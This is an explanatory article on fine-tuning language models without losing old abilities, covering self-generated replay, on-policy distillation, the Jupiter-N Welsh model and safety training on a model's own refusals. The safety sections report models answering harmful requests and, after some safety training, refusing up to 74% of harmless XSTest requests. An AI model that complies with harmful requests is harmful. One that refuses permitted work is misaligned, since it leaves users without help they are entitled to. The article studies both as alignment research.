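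For such cases, the hospital could have the original model answer from the question alone and keep the correct responses. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, training on responses like these changed the mathematics scores very little. For questions the model gets wrong, the prompt could include the final answer but no worked reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still wrote 88% of its usual doubt words when given the solution without its reasoning trace, and Olmo's responses kept 91% of their usual length when it learned from demonstrations without traces.

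Letting the model see the answer at all can harm it, as happened with Amazon's Nova and with Qwen3-8B in the code experiment. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics runs, Qwen3-8B did about as well on the training problems with trace-free solutions as with reinforcement learning, but its AIME 2024 score kept falling. The hospital would notice a similar decline only if it tested the model on hard, unrelated problems during training.

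## A company assistant and a Welsh-speaking model

Rewriting requires a question and a reference answer, but an organisation that wants a model to know its internal documents often has only the documents. In October 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines described training Qwen3-8B on its own documents while mixing in chat answers that the model had written beforehand. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how the developer Locai Labs used a similar recipe at a much larger scale to teach Welsh to a 120-billion-parameter model. Only the Thinking Machines project includes a full-size comparison run without the mixture.

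### Teaching Qwen3-8B a company's documents

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's documents and still followed instructions. It tested knowledge with internal questions about the documents and instruction following with IFEval. Qwen's original training data is not public, so the researchers had Qwen3-8B answer the prompts from Tülu 3's public chat and instruction data. They then trained the model on different mixtures of the documents and this chat data. Scores are percentages.

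| Training of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Replacing 30% of the data with chat prevented 34 points of the 40-point loss on IFEval, but also removed 7 of the 25 points gained on the documents. No mixture, even with more chat, kept the original IFEval score, and neither did training on chat alone. The score fell during training in every run. When the learning rate decreased steadily, the score levelled off and began to recover, but never returned to its starting point.

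Answers written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat abilities better than answers by the larger Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen3-32B is a stronger model from the same family. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

Training on raw company documents also made the model worse at answering questions, even though questions are a very different kind of prompt. The label experiment with the chat answers, by contrast, found some separation between prompts that resembled the training data and prompts that didn't.

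### Repair by on-policy distillation

The last row of the table adds a second stage, on-policy distillation, in which the original Qwen3-8B serves as the teacher and the trained model as the student. The student answers a Tülu 3 prompt, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token of that answer. The reward for token y_t is

r_t = ln p₀(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln p(y_t | x, y_<t)

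where p₀ is the original model and p is the student. Training then proceeds as in reinforcement learning, but with a separate reward for each token.

Suppose a user asks for a reply without commas. At some point the student gives a comma a probability of 0.4 and the word "and" 0.6, while the original model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. A comma then earns ln(0.05/0.4) ≈ −2.08 and "and" earns ln(0.95/0.6) ≈ 0.46. Averaged over what the student would write, the reward is

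0.4 × (−2.08) + 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ −0.56

This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖p₀), so raising the reward brings the student closer to the original model. The self-distillation method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues compares the two models in much the same way, but its teacher has a demonstration in its prompt. In the repair, both models get the same prompt and differ only in their weights.

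Nobody has to judge whether the answers are right. The teacher can also score a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less compute than writing one, and even an unfinished answer provides useful rewards. Each reward depends only on the current token, not on the tokens that follow. Thinking Machines tried taking later tokens into account and saw no improvement.

Scoring every token makes training much faster than giving each attempt a single score. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation requires a teacher that already has the ability, but someone repairing a fine-tuned model can usually use the original model, because its weights still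 exist.

Ordinary next-token training on the company's documents comes first because on-policy distillation would not have taught the student the facts in them. Distillation can only adjust the probabilities of things the student sometimes writes, and a model that has never seen the documents will almost never write those facts.

The repair recovered four of the six IFEval points that the mixture had lost. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 85% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the remaining two-point gap could be due to chance. Surprisingly, the score on the documents rose from 36% to 41%, although this stage included no documents. The model may have stored some facts that it couldn't use well until it got better at answering questions. The researchers don't report how many questions their test has, so the rise could also be noise.

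When De la Fuente and Conmy repaired a model by SFT on its earlier answers, they erased almost all of the new lesson, a worse result than Thinking Machines got. The kind of lesson may explain the difference. An attitude affects answers to many kinds of requests, so training on old answers directly counteracts it, whereas ordinary chat prompts rarely ask about a company's documents. The repair method may also matter, because Thinking Machines did not compare its own with SFT on the same prompts.

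### When the repair falls short

The table has no result for repairing the model trained on documents alone, which had lost 40 points. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues applied the same kind of repair to models that had been trained without mixing, and it recovered between 45% and 81% of the loss on older abilities.

Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, tried to repair two heavily specialised models: a medical model built from Qwen3-8B and a Qwen3-4B they had trained to play fictional characters. The original model was the teacher for general prompts, and the specialised model was the teacher for prompts from its own field. The general average covers nine tests, including IFEval.

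| Model | Stage | IFEval | General average | Specialist average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Original | 84.7 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| | Specialised | 49.0 | 41.0 | 54.5 |
| | Plain repair | 48.1 | 42.3 | 54.8 |
| | Modified repair | 59.9 | 45.8 | 54.7 |
| Role-play | Original | 83.2 | 53.4 | 30.9 |
| | Specialised | 67.7 | 30.9 | 41.1 |
| | Plain repair | 79.7 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| | Modified repair | 80.4 | 49.1 | 45.0 |

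Plain repair restored most of the role-play model's instruction following but none of the medical model's. Chen, Ou and colleagues found that the updates from the two teachers usually conflicted, partly cancelling each other out. Their modified version makes three updates towards the original model for every one towards the specialist, and trains on the answers where student and teacher disagree most. It still recovered less than a third of the score the medical model had lost on IFEval.

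The company assistant had no second teacher, so it avoided this conflict. It also had much less to recover, because the chat data had already prevented most of the loss. A hospital that trains only on its documents and plans to repair the model afterwards can't count on a similar result.

It should also check the repaired model's actual performance. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports two runs on instruction-following prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and concludes that a lower distillation loss does not ensure better instruction following.

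The correction can also run alongside the new training. *RAFT* (2026) combines SFT on the new field with on-policy distillation from the original instruction-tuned model, so that the student's own answers stay close to the old behaviour. In a related method, described in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 follow their reinforcement learning stages with a final round of distillation from an earlier version of the model, which restores abilities that declined during those stages.

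### Drift on a fixed set of the model's own answers

Even training on chat alone lowered the assistant's IFEval score, although Qwen3-8B had written all of the answers. To isolate this effect, Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer Tülu 3 prompts at a temperature of 1.0, then used SFT to train the same model on those answers, unfiltered and unchanged. The model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate.

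On average, as the medical section explains, a model's own text gives no push at the start. But each update uses a small batch. Take a token that the original model writes with a probability of 0.9, and suppose a batch contains 64 places where it could appear. The share that actually contain it will typically miss 0.9 by

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 64) ≈ 0.04

One batch therefore pushes the probability up and the next may push it down, and these errors don't cancel exactly. Once the model has moved, the data starts to pull it back, but every new batch adds more noise.

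A simplified calculation shows why the learning rate matters. Let w be the distance of one weight from its original value, h the strength of the pull back, and ε the noise in each batch, with standard deviation σ. An update at learning rate η gives

w_new = (1 − ηh) w + ηε

For a small learning rate η, the typical distance settles at about σ√(η/2h), so dividing the learning rate by four halves the distance. This is consistent with the model's partial recovery as the learning rate fell. By the time the rate was low enough for a full recovery, it had reached zero and training had stopped.

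Long answers add a second problem, which Thinking Machines emphasises. The dataset contains only text that the original model wrote, which was on-policy at first but becomes less so with every update. Once training has changed the model slightly, it begins some answers differently and reaches points that never occur in the dataset, so nothing corrects what it writes next. Small errors can then build up over the length of an answer.

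On-policy distillation avoids both problems. If the student's probabilities match the original model's, every token has a reward of ln 1 = 0, so even an unusual sample doesn't change the student's weights. The student also writes new answers throughout training, so the teacher can correct the kind of answers it currently produces. Matching the original model's full probabilities, as Marek and colleagues did, reduces the noise but still relies on fixed text.

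The drift is sometimes small. When Kim and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct responses, its scores on three mathematics tests changed by less than four points. Thinking Machines used the learning rate it had chosen for training on documents, which was probably higher than a model's own text requires. But the old and new examples in a mixture share one learning rate, and a rate high enough for the model to learn the new material also lets it drift on the old.

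### The nine parts of Jupiter-N's training data

Jupiter-N started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights and uses about 12 billion of them for each token. Users can switch its reasoning on or off. NVIDIA has published the model's training data, so Locai Labs could replay some of the real examples as well as generate new ones. Drayson calls this combination Forget-Me-Not.

The aims were to add Welsh, which the original did not officially support, improve the model's work at a computer's command line, and give it more knowledge of British customs. The training data had nine parts:

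| Dataset | Examples | Tokens (millions) | Where the responses came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 | A public NVIDIA dataset |
| Welsh chat | 20,000 | 35.9 | NVIDIA instruction data, translated by a Qwen model |
| Welsh Parliament proceedings | 19,600 | 7.2 | Professional translators |
| Welsh legislation | 17,900 | 2.6 | Professional translators |
| Nemotron IF Chat | 15,000 | 52.0 | Nemotron's original training data |
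| Synthetic replay | 8,200 | 13.3 | Nemotron 3 Super |
| Extended reasoning | 2,060 | 3.3 | Nemotron 3 Super |
| Questions about the model's identity | 2,000 | 0.2 | Nemotron 3 Super, with Jupiter-N's identity in its prompt |
| British culture | 1,410 | 1.4 | Qwen3 235B |

Nemotron generated the synthetic replay data by answering requests from UltraChat, with reasoning on for some and off for others. The extended reasoning examples also contain the original model's text, though Locai Labs' model card, *Jupiter N 120B*, credits a dataset published by someone else. Nemotron wrote the identity examples with a description of Jupiter-N in its prompt. Locai Labs removed that description before training, so these examples teach a new identity and do nothing to preserve the old behaviour.

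Drayson puts the on-policy share at 22% of the examples and defines on-policy data as text from the unmodified Nemotron 3 Super. The table gives that figure only if IF Chat counts as well:

(8,200 + 2,060 + 15,000) / 116,170 ≈ 21.7%

But Nemotron did not write the IF Chat answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers a smaller model in the family, reports that GPT-OSS-120B and two large Qwen3 models wrote the chat and instruction-following responses. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the larger model reused the smaller one's chat data. IF Chat is therefore replay in the strict sense, not self-generated text. Excluding it leaves 10,260 examples of self-generated replay, which make up 8.8% of all examples and 2.3% of the listed tokens.

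Self-generated replay may have made up a larger share of the data the model actually trained on. The terminal sessions average almost 20,000 tokens each, and the training software used a sequence length of 2,048 tokens. If it cut longer texts at that point, the terminal sessions would have shrunk from 596 million tokens to at most 61 million. The replay examples average about 1,600 tokens, so they would have lost much less and might have made up around a tenth of the remaining tokens.

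Locai Labs chose the terminal sessions by how uncertain the original model was. For each of 226,000 candidates, Nemotron received the opening request and wrote 32 tokens, always choosing the likeliest one. At each position, the researchers took the 20 most likely tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and 20 equally likely ones give 3.0. Locai Labs averaged the entropy over the 32 positions and kept the 30,000 sessions with the highest values. Diao and colleagues traced much of the forgetting to places where a model confidently predicts one token and the training text has another. Although selecting for high entropy favors unfamiliar examples, it may have avoided some of these conflicts, at least near the start of each session.

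### Gentle training and its results

Locai Labs trained for one pass with LoRA at rank 16. An alpha of 32 multiplied the add-on's effect by 32/16 = 2. The learning rate fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, each update used 64 examples, and the loss covered only the assistant's responses. The run took 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight NVIDIA H200 processors.

All scores are percentages. On AgentHarm, which contains 110 malicious tasks, lower scores are better.

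| Test | Reasoning | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | On | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| IFEval | On | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| IFEval | Off | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| IFBench | On | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| IFBench | Off | 37.4 | 41.8 |
| Terminal Bench 2, medium tasks | On | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Welsh ARC-Easy | Off | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Welsh MMLU-Lite | Off | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| AgentHarm | On | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| AgentHarm | Off | 78.6 | 73.4 |

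The headline gains come from small tests. The Terminal Bench subset has 55 tasks, so the 9.1-point gain is five tasks, or about one standard error assuming the two models' results are independent. Welsh ARC-Easy has 50 questions, so the 18-point gain is nine questions. Scores also rose on the other Welsh test, which has 400 questions, so the model's Welsh probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

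The terminal skills were not new either. The original model had already trained on 84,864 terminal examples made by the same method, according to *Nemotron 3 Super*.

IFBench tests whether a model can satisfy several conditions in one response. The gains on IFBench may come from IF Chat, because NVIDIA built its instruction-following data from the training portions of IFEval and IFBench and kept only responses that passed those benchmarks' checks. The Welsh chat examples are translations from the same collection. Like the MultiNLI examples that Reynolds mixed in, this data trains the tested skill directly, so a higher score is not evidence that self-generated text preserved that skill.

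GSM8K and IFEval with reasoning on are better tests of forgetting, and neither score fell. The GSM8K scores differ by six problems out of 1,319. But the original model already solved almost all of GSM8K, and in the chat-answer experiments the losses were largest on hard mathematics. Locai Labs reports no results for Jupiter-N on AIME, GPQA or LiveCodeBench, so the model could have lost some of its ability to solve long problems without the table showing it.

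Locai Labs also reports no full-size run without the replay data, so we can't tell how much forgetting the data prevented. LoRA, a low learning rate and a single pass all tend to limit forgetting, and larger models often forget less, so Jupiter-N's scores might have been much the same without any self-generated text. Jupiter-N is still good evidence that a small team can add a language to a large reasoning model without an obvious loss of arithmetic or instruction following.

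### The trials on a smaller model

The closest thing to a control is in the report's appendix. Before the main run, Locai Labs tried different mixtures on Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, always including the identity and British culture examples. These are the results with reasoning on:

| Training of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Without synthetic replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
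| With synthetic replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

With replay, the model recovered most of its small loss on IFEval but none of its larger loss on GSM8K. The IFEval recovery was about 11 of 541 prompts, and replay may not have caused it, because the researchers also changed the learning rate and other settings between runs.

The GSM8K result is harder to reconcile with the experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which a model's own dialogues protected its arithmetic even after the researchers had removed the mathematics from them. One possible reason is that the replay text may have come from another model. Drayson doesn't say which model wrote it for these trials, but if it was the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron, the 4-billion-parameter model was training on text from a larger related model.

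A second set of trials, with reasoning off, added the Welsh data:

| Training of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | IFEval | GSM8K | Welsh MMLU-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 84.1 | 29.3 |
| Synthetic replay | 80.0 | 85.0 | – |
| Replay and professional translations | 79.9 | 84.2 | 30.8 |
| Replay and translated chat | 76.9 | 85.4 | 37.5 |

Here arithmetic scores held up, but instruction following got worse. The translated chat taught the most Welsh but came with the largest drop on IFEval, 6.8 points below the original model, despite the replay. Locai Labs responded by adding IF Chat to the final mixture, and Drayson credits the combined replay with the better scores at full size. But the full-size model was also 30 times as large as the earlier one, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

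Repeating the full-size run without the 10,260 self-generated examples would take about 74 GPU-hours. A second repeat that also left out IF Chat would separate the effect of the model's own text from that of its old training data.

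## Safety training with the model's own refusals

Preserving the original model's behaviour is a drawback when some of that behaviour is harmful. Many reasoning models help with requests they should refuse, and the training that corrects this can weaken their reasoning. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own refusals, then trained it on those refusals and its ordinary answers to harmless requests. The models became safer and lost little or no reasoning ability.

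### The safety tax

Reasoning training can weaken refusals even when its examples contain nothing harmful, as Ren and colleagues found with mathematics. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how reasoning training affects safety and how safety training affects reasoning. They compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it, and then fine-tuned s1.1 on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safer responses. The reasoning average covers AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, and the last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

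| Model | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain examples | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal examples | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning traces written by another model. DirectRefusal pairs every request with the same short trace and an immediate refusal. Training on DirectRefusal made s1.1 worse at reasoning than the Qwen model was before any reasoning training, and training on empty traces has a similar effect. Neither dataset contained harmless requests, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to keep reasoning at length on other requests.

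Huang and colleagues call the lost reasoning ability the safety tax. After the SafeChain training, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1.0 point on GPQA, while s1.1 lost 7.1. SafeChain's traces were probably closer to R1-Distill-Qwen's own outputs, because the model that wrote them was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But the training reduced R1-Distill-Qwen's harmful answers only slightly, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

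Good reasoning and reliable refusals can coexist. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models.

### SafeChain's 40,000 examples and STAR-1's 1,000

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started with 50,000 harmful and harmless requests. R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered each one five times. The researchers kept a request only if Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, labeled all five answers safe. They then picked one of the five answers to each remaining request at random. This left 40,000 examples, 17,888 with harmful requests and 22,112 with harmless ones.

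For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) selected training examples much more strictly. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each request, with a safety policy for that kind of harm included in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the responses on safety, use of the policy and soundness of reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers chose 1,000 of these, keeping a balance of subjects and sources.

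They also compared the two datasets on the same models. Each cell gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, then the average score on five reasoning tests.

| Training data | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 44.2 | 45.4 / 60.4 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 / 41.3 | 67.1 / 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 / 40.0 | 70.6 / 59.7 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 90.3 / 43.0 | 93.3 / 57.4 |

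STAR-1 made both models much safer than SafeChain did. It lowered the smaller model's reasoning score less than SafeChain did and the larger model's more, though each test used a single attempt per problem, and two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.0 points the larger model lost. Across five R1-Distill models, STAR-1 raised safety scores by an average of 40.0 points and lowered reasoning scores by an average of 1.1.

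These safety tests contain only harmful requests. This favours STAR-1, whose examples all start from harmful requests, over SafeChain, where fewer than half do. Careful selection still seems to matter, since safety reached only 76.0% and 83.9% when Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 of their own lower-scoring examples.

The reasoning loss from STAR-1 can be much larger. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1 at five times the learning rate, and its average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. They also had s1.1 reword the examples before training, as Yang and colleagues had done with other data. With rewording, the score after training rose only from 40.7% to 44.1% for STAR-1, but from 18.5% to 48.7% for DirectRefusal. In both cases, at least 96% of responses to harmful requests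 were still safe.

### How ThinkSafe makes its data

Lee and colleagues used SafeChain's requests and discarded its answers. They put this instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The original model then wrote a reasoning trace and a refusal. It answered harmless requests as usual.

Llama-Guard checked both kinds of response and removed the unsafe ones. For Qwen3-8B, it rejected 0.16% of the responses to harmful requests and 0.74% of the others, leaving roughly 17,900 refusals and 21,900 ordinary answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it rejected 12.9% and 11.0%, respectively.

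The researchers then removed the instruction and trained the model with LoRA for three passes through the requests and responses. This taught the model to refuse harmful requests without being told they were harmful.

Shenfeld and colleagues' result for correct answers also holds for safe ones. Keeping only the responses that the guard accepts changes the original model's distribution as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence, while excluding everything the guard rejects. If the guard accepts a share α of the original model's responses to a request, the divergence is −ln α. For Qwen3-8B on harmless requests, α averages 0.9926, which gives a divergence of about 0.007 nats. If the model refuses a harmful request only one time in 20, the divergence is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 nats, and the trainers would need about 20 samples to get one refusal.

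The instruction makes refusals much easier to collect, but it also changes how the model words them, so they diverge somewhat from its original outputs. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which their data stays closer to the original model than a teacher's data does, but they don't measure whether it holds. The original model did predict their data much better than STAR-1's. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on their data, compared with 7.35 on STAR-1.

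### Safety and reasoning scores

In the table, "harmful" is the average percentage of harmful responses on three tests. "Needless refusals" is the percentage the model refused of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. "Reasoning" is the average score on AIME, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA.

| Model | Training data | Harmful | Needless refusals | Reasoning |
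|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| | DirectRefusal | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| | SafeChain | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| | STAR-1 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| | ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| | DirectRefusal | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| | SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| | STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| | ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

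Of the methods compared, ThinkSafe made Qwen3-8B by far the safest, without causing many needless refusals. On the Llama model, STAR-1 prevented more harmful responses than ThinkSafe, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 3.2 points and caused more needless refusals. ThinkSafe also made Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B safer, and their reasoning scores changed by less than half a point.

Qwen3-8B's apparent gain in reasoning probably comes from answer format. In these tests, the original model scored 50.7% on GPQA and 85.3% on GSM8K, while other researchers measured 60.2% and 95.3% for the same model. Every kind of safety training raised the GPQA score, and none raised the MATH-500 score. So safety training hardly reduced this model's reasoning, even with an outside teacher, which left little "safety tax" to avoid.

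The comparison also probably understates STAR-1's effects. Lee and colleagues report using LoRA throughout, while Wang and colleagues trained all the weights. After STAR-1 training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful responses to 47.9% of StrongREJECT requests in Lee and colleagues' results and 1.0% in Wang and colleagues'. If the LoRA training was weaker, it would have reduced both the safety gain and the damage to reasoning.

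A swap between two small models is better evidence that the source of the text matters. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B each trained on data that the other had generated with the ThinkSafe method. Both got worse at reasoning, and Qwen3 lost 22.6 points. Qwen3 is the better reasoner, so a weaker teacher can't explain R1-Distill's loss. The reasoning-style explanation from the chat-answer experiments fits both losses.

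The refusals also need their reasoning traces. When the researchers removed these traces but kept the ones for harmless requests, Qwen3-4B's reasoning average fell from 77.2% to 57.8%.

### Cost compared with reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two methods that sample new responses throughout training, but only on Qwen3-0.6B. The first, reinforcement learning with GRPO, used the guard's estimate that a response was safe as the reward, plus a reward for a properly formatted trace. The second, on-policy self-distillation, used the original model as the teacher, with the refusal instruction in its prompt. The safety average combines the three harmful-response rates with the rate of needless refusals, so lower is better. Hours were measured on two NVIDIA H100 processors, and ThinkSafe's include generating the data.

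| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe, matching full probabilities on harmless requests | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe took about a seventh as long as reinforcement learning and produced a safer model, but that model scored 1.7 points lower on reasoning. Training the model to match the original's full probabilities on harmless requests closed most of that gap. Marek and colleagues had found that this method prevented forgetting best. The reinforcement learning run gave no reward for helpful answers, and adding one might have improved its results.

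On-policy training may be worthwhile in other settings. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of five models and got a better balance of safety and reasoning than with their reproduction of ThinkSafe, especially in the smallest models. They first searched for an effective instruction by measuring how often each candidate turned the original model's unsafe responses into safe ones. This rate ranged from 9% to 78% among the instructions they trained with, and instructions with higher rates produced safer models.

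They also found that a refusal instruction changes the model's probabilities mostly within the first ten tokens of a response, especially for openings such as "Sure" and "Here". SFT on complete refusals also trains hundreds of later tokens that have little to do with the decision to refuse. *EOPSA* (2026) trains on only about 2% of the tokens and reports better safety and reasoning than training on all of them.

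### What the model's own text carries over

Training on self-generated text can also undo improvements. The clearest measurement is still de la Fuente and Conmy's repair of Qwen3-32B, which brought back almost all of the harmful behaviour that the new training had removed. Mixing in the same answers from the start did not have this effect, so the new training can still change the model's behaviour if the model sees both together.

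Lee and colleagues ran a similar test without the refusal instruction. They had Qwen3-8B answer each request five times and kept a request only if the guard accepted all five answers. After training on these answers, the model's safety average was 21.3, compared with 19.6 before training and 4.5 with the instruction. The model still misbehaved about as often as before, even though the guard had accepted every training answer.

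This is because the selection rule left few of the requests on which the model most needed to change. A request that the model handles safely 90% of the time has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of passing, while one that it handles safely half the time has a 3% chance. Jupiter-N's score on malicious tasks also stayed close to the original model's, but there was no comparison run to show whether its replay data was the reason.

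Unsafe answers can also get through the filter. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, Llama-Guard agreed with human judgments on 88.2% of 272 responses. ThinkSafe uses the same guard to choose the training data and to score the trained model, so the results would not reveal any kind of unsafe answer that the guard misses. Filtering with a different guard, WildGuard, gave nearly the same scores, which is somewhat reassuring, though those scores also came from Llama-Guard.

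Some harms fall outside a guard model's categories. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse to write manipulative political messages. Llama-Guard's election category covers only false information about how elections work, so the researchers used WildGuard to check whether the model had refused. With one attempt per request and an instruction to refuse, the model produced no acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the requests. Dropping those requests would have left it untrained on some of the cases where it is most inclined to comply, so the researchers retried them with stronger instructions, which reduced the share to 0.2%.

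None of these studies measured whether self-generated text preserves false beliefs. The KL argument suggests it would, to the extent the text expresses them, and a safety guard doesn't check facts. Suppose the hospital's model recommends an outdated drug dose and the new data corrects it. If the generated text rarely mentions the drug, the correction should mostly survive, as the company's facts did in the Thinking Machines experiment. If the general questions include one about that dose, the model trains on both the old answer and the new one. The hospital can search the generated text for subjects it wants to correct, but errors it doesn't know about will probably remain, with or without mixing.

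### Harmless requests and needless refusals

Besides protecting reasoning, harmless requests in the training data help keep the model from refusing needlessly. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals alone, unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but needless refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent safety may have come from the model refusing almost anything that sounded dangerous.

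Very few examples can have this effect. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each of three safety datasets. The share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, so the model evidently already had the ability to refuse. But it answered only 30% to 52% of XSTest's harmless requests, down from 100%. The ten examples from one dataset, R1-ACT, were all harmful requests, and after training on them the model answered 44% of the harmless XSTest requests. After training on all 959 R1-ACT examples, which include some harmless requests, it answered 81%.

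The rate of needless refusals also depends on who answers the harmless requests in the training data. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues trained on refusals mixed with answered harmless requests. The rate was 15.2% with SafeChain's answers and 5.2% with Qwen's own answers to requests from the same source.

Ordinary questions about cooking or grammar do little to teach a model when not to refuse. Half of SafeChain's harmless requests are worded like attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, which may be one reason ThinkSafe caused so few needless refusals. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn STAR-1's harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure. Adding up to 915 of these, with answers by DeepSeek-R1, raised two models' answer rate on XSTest from 68.9% to 78.1% but lowered safety from 94.0% to 90.3%.

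López-Ávila and colleagues got a better tradeoff by training on pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, needless refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. A hospital would need such pairs about overdoses and poisons, because its staff have good reasons to ask about lethal doses.
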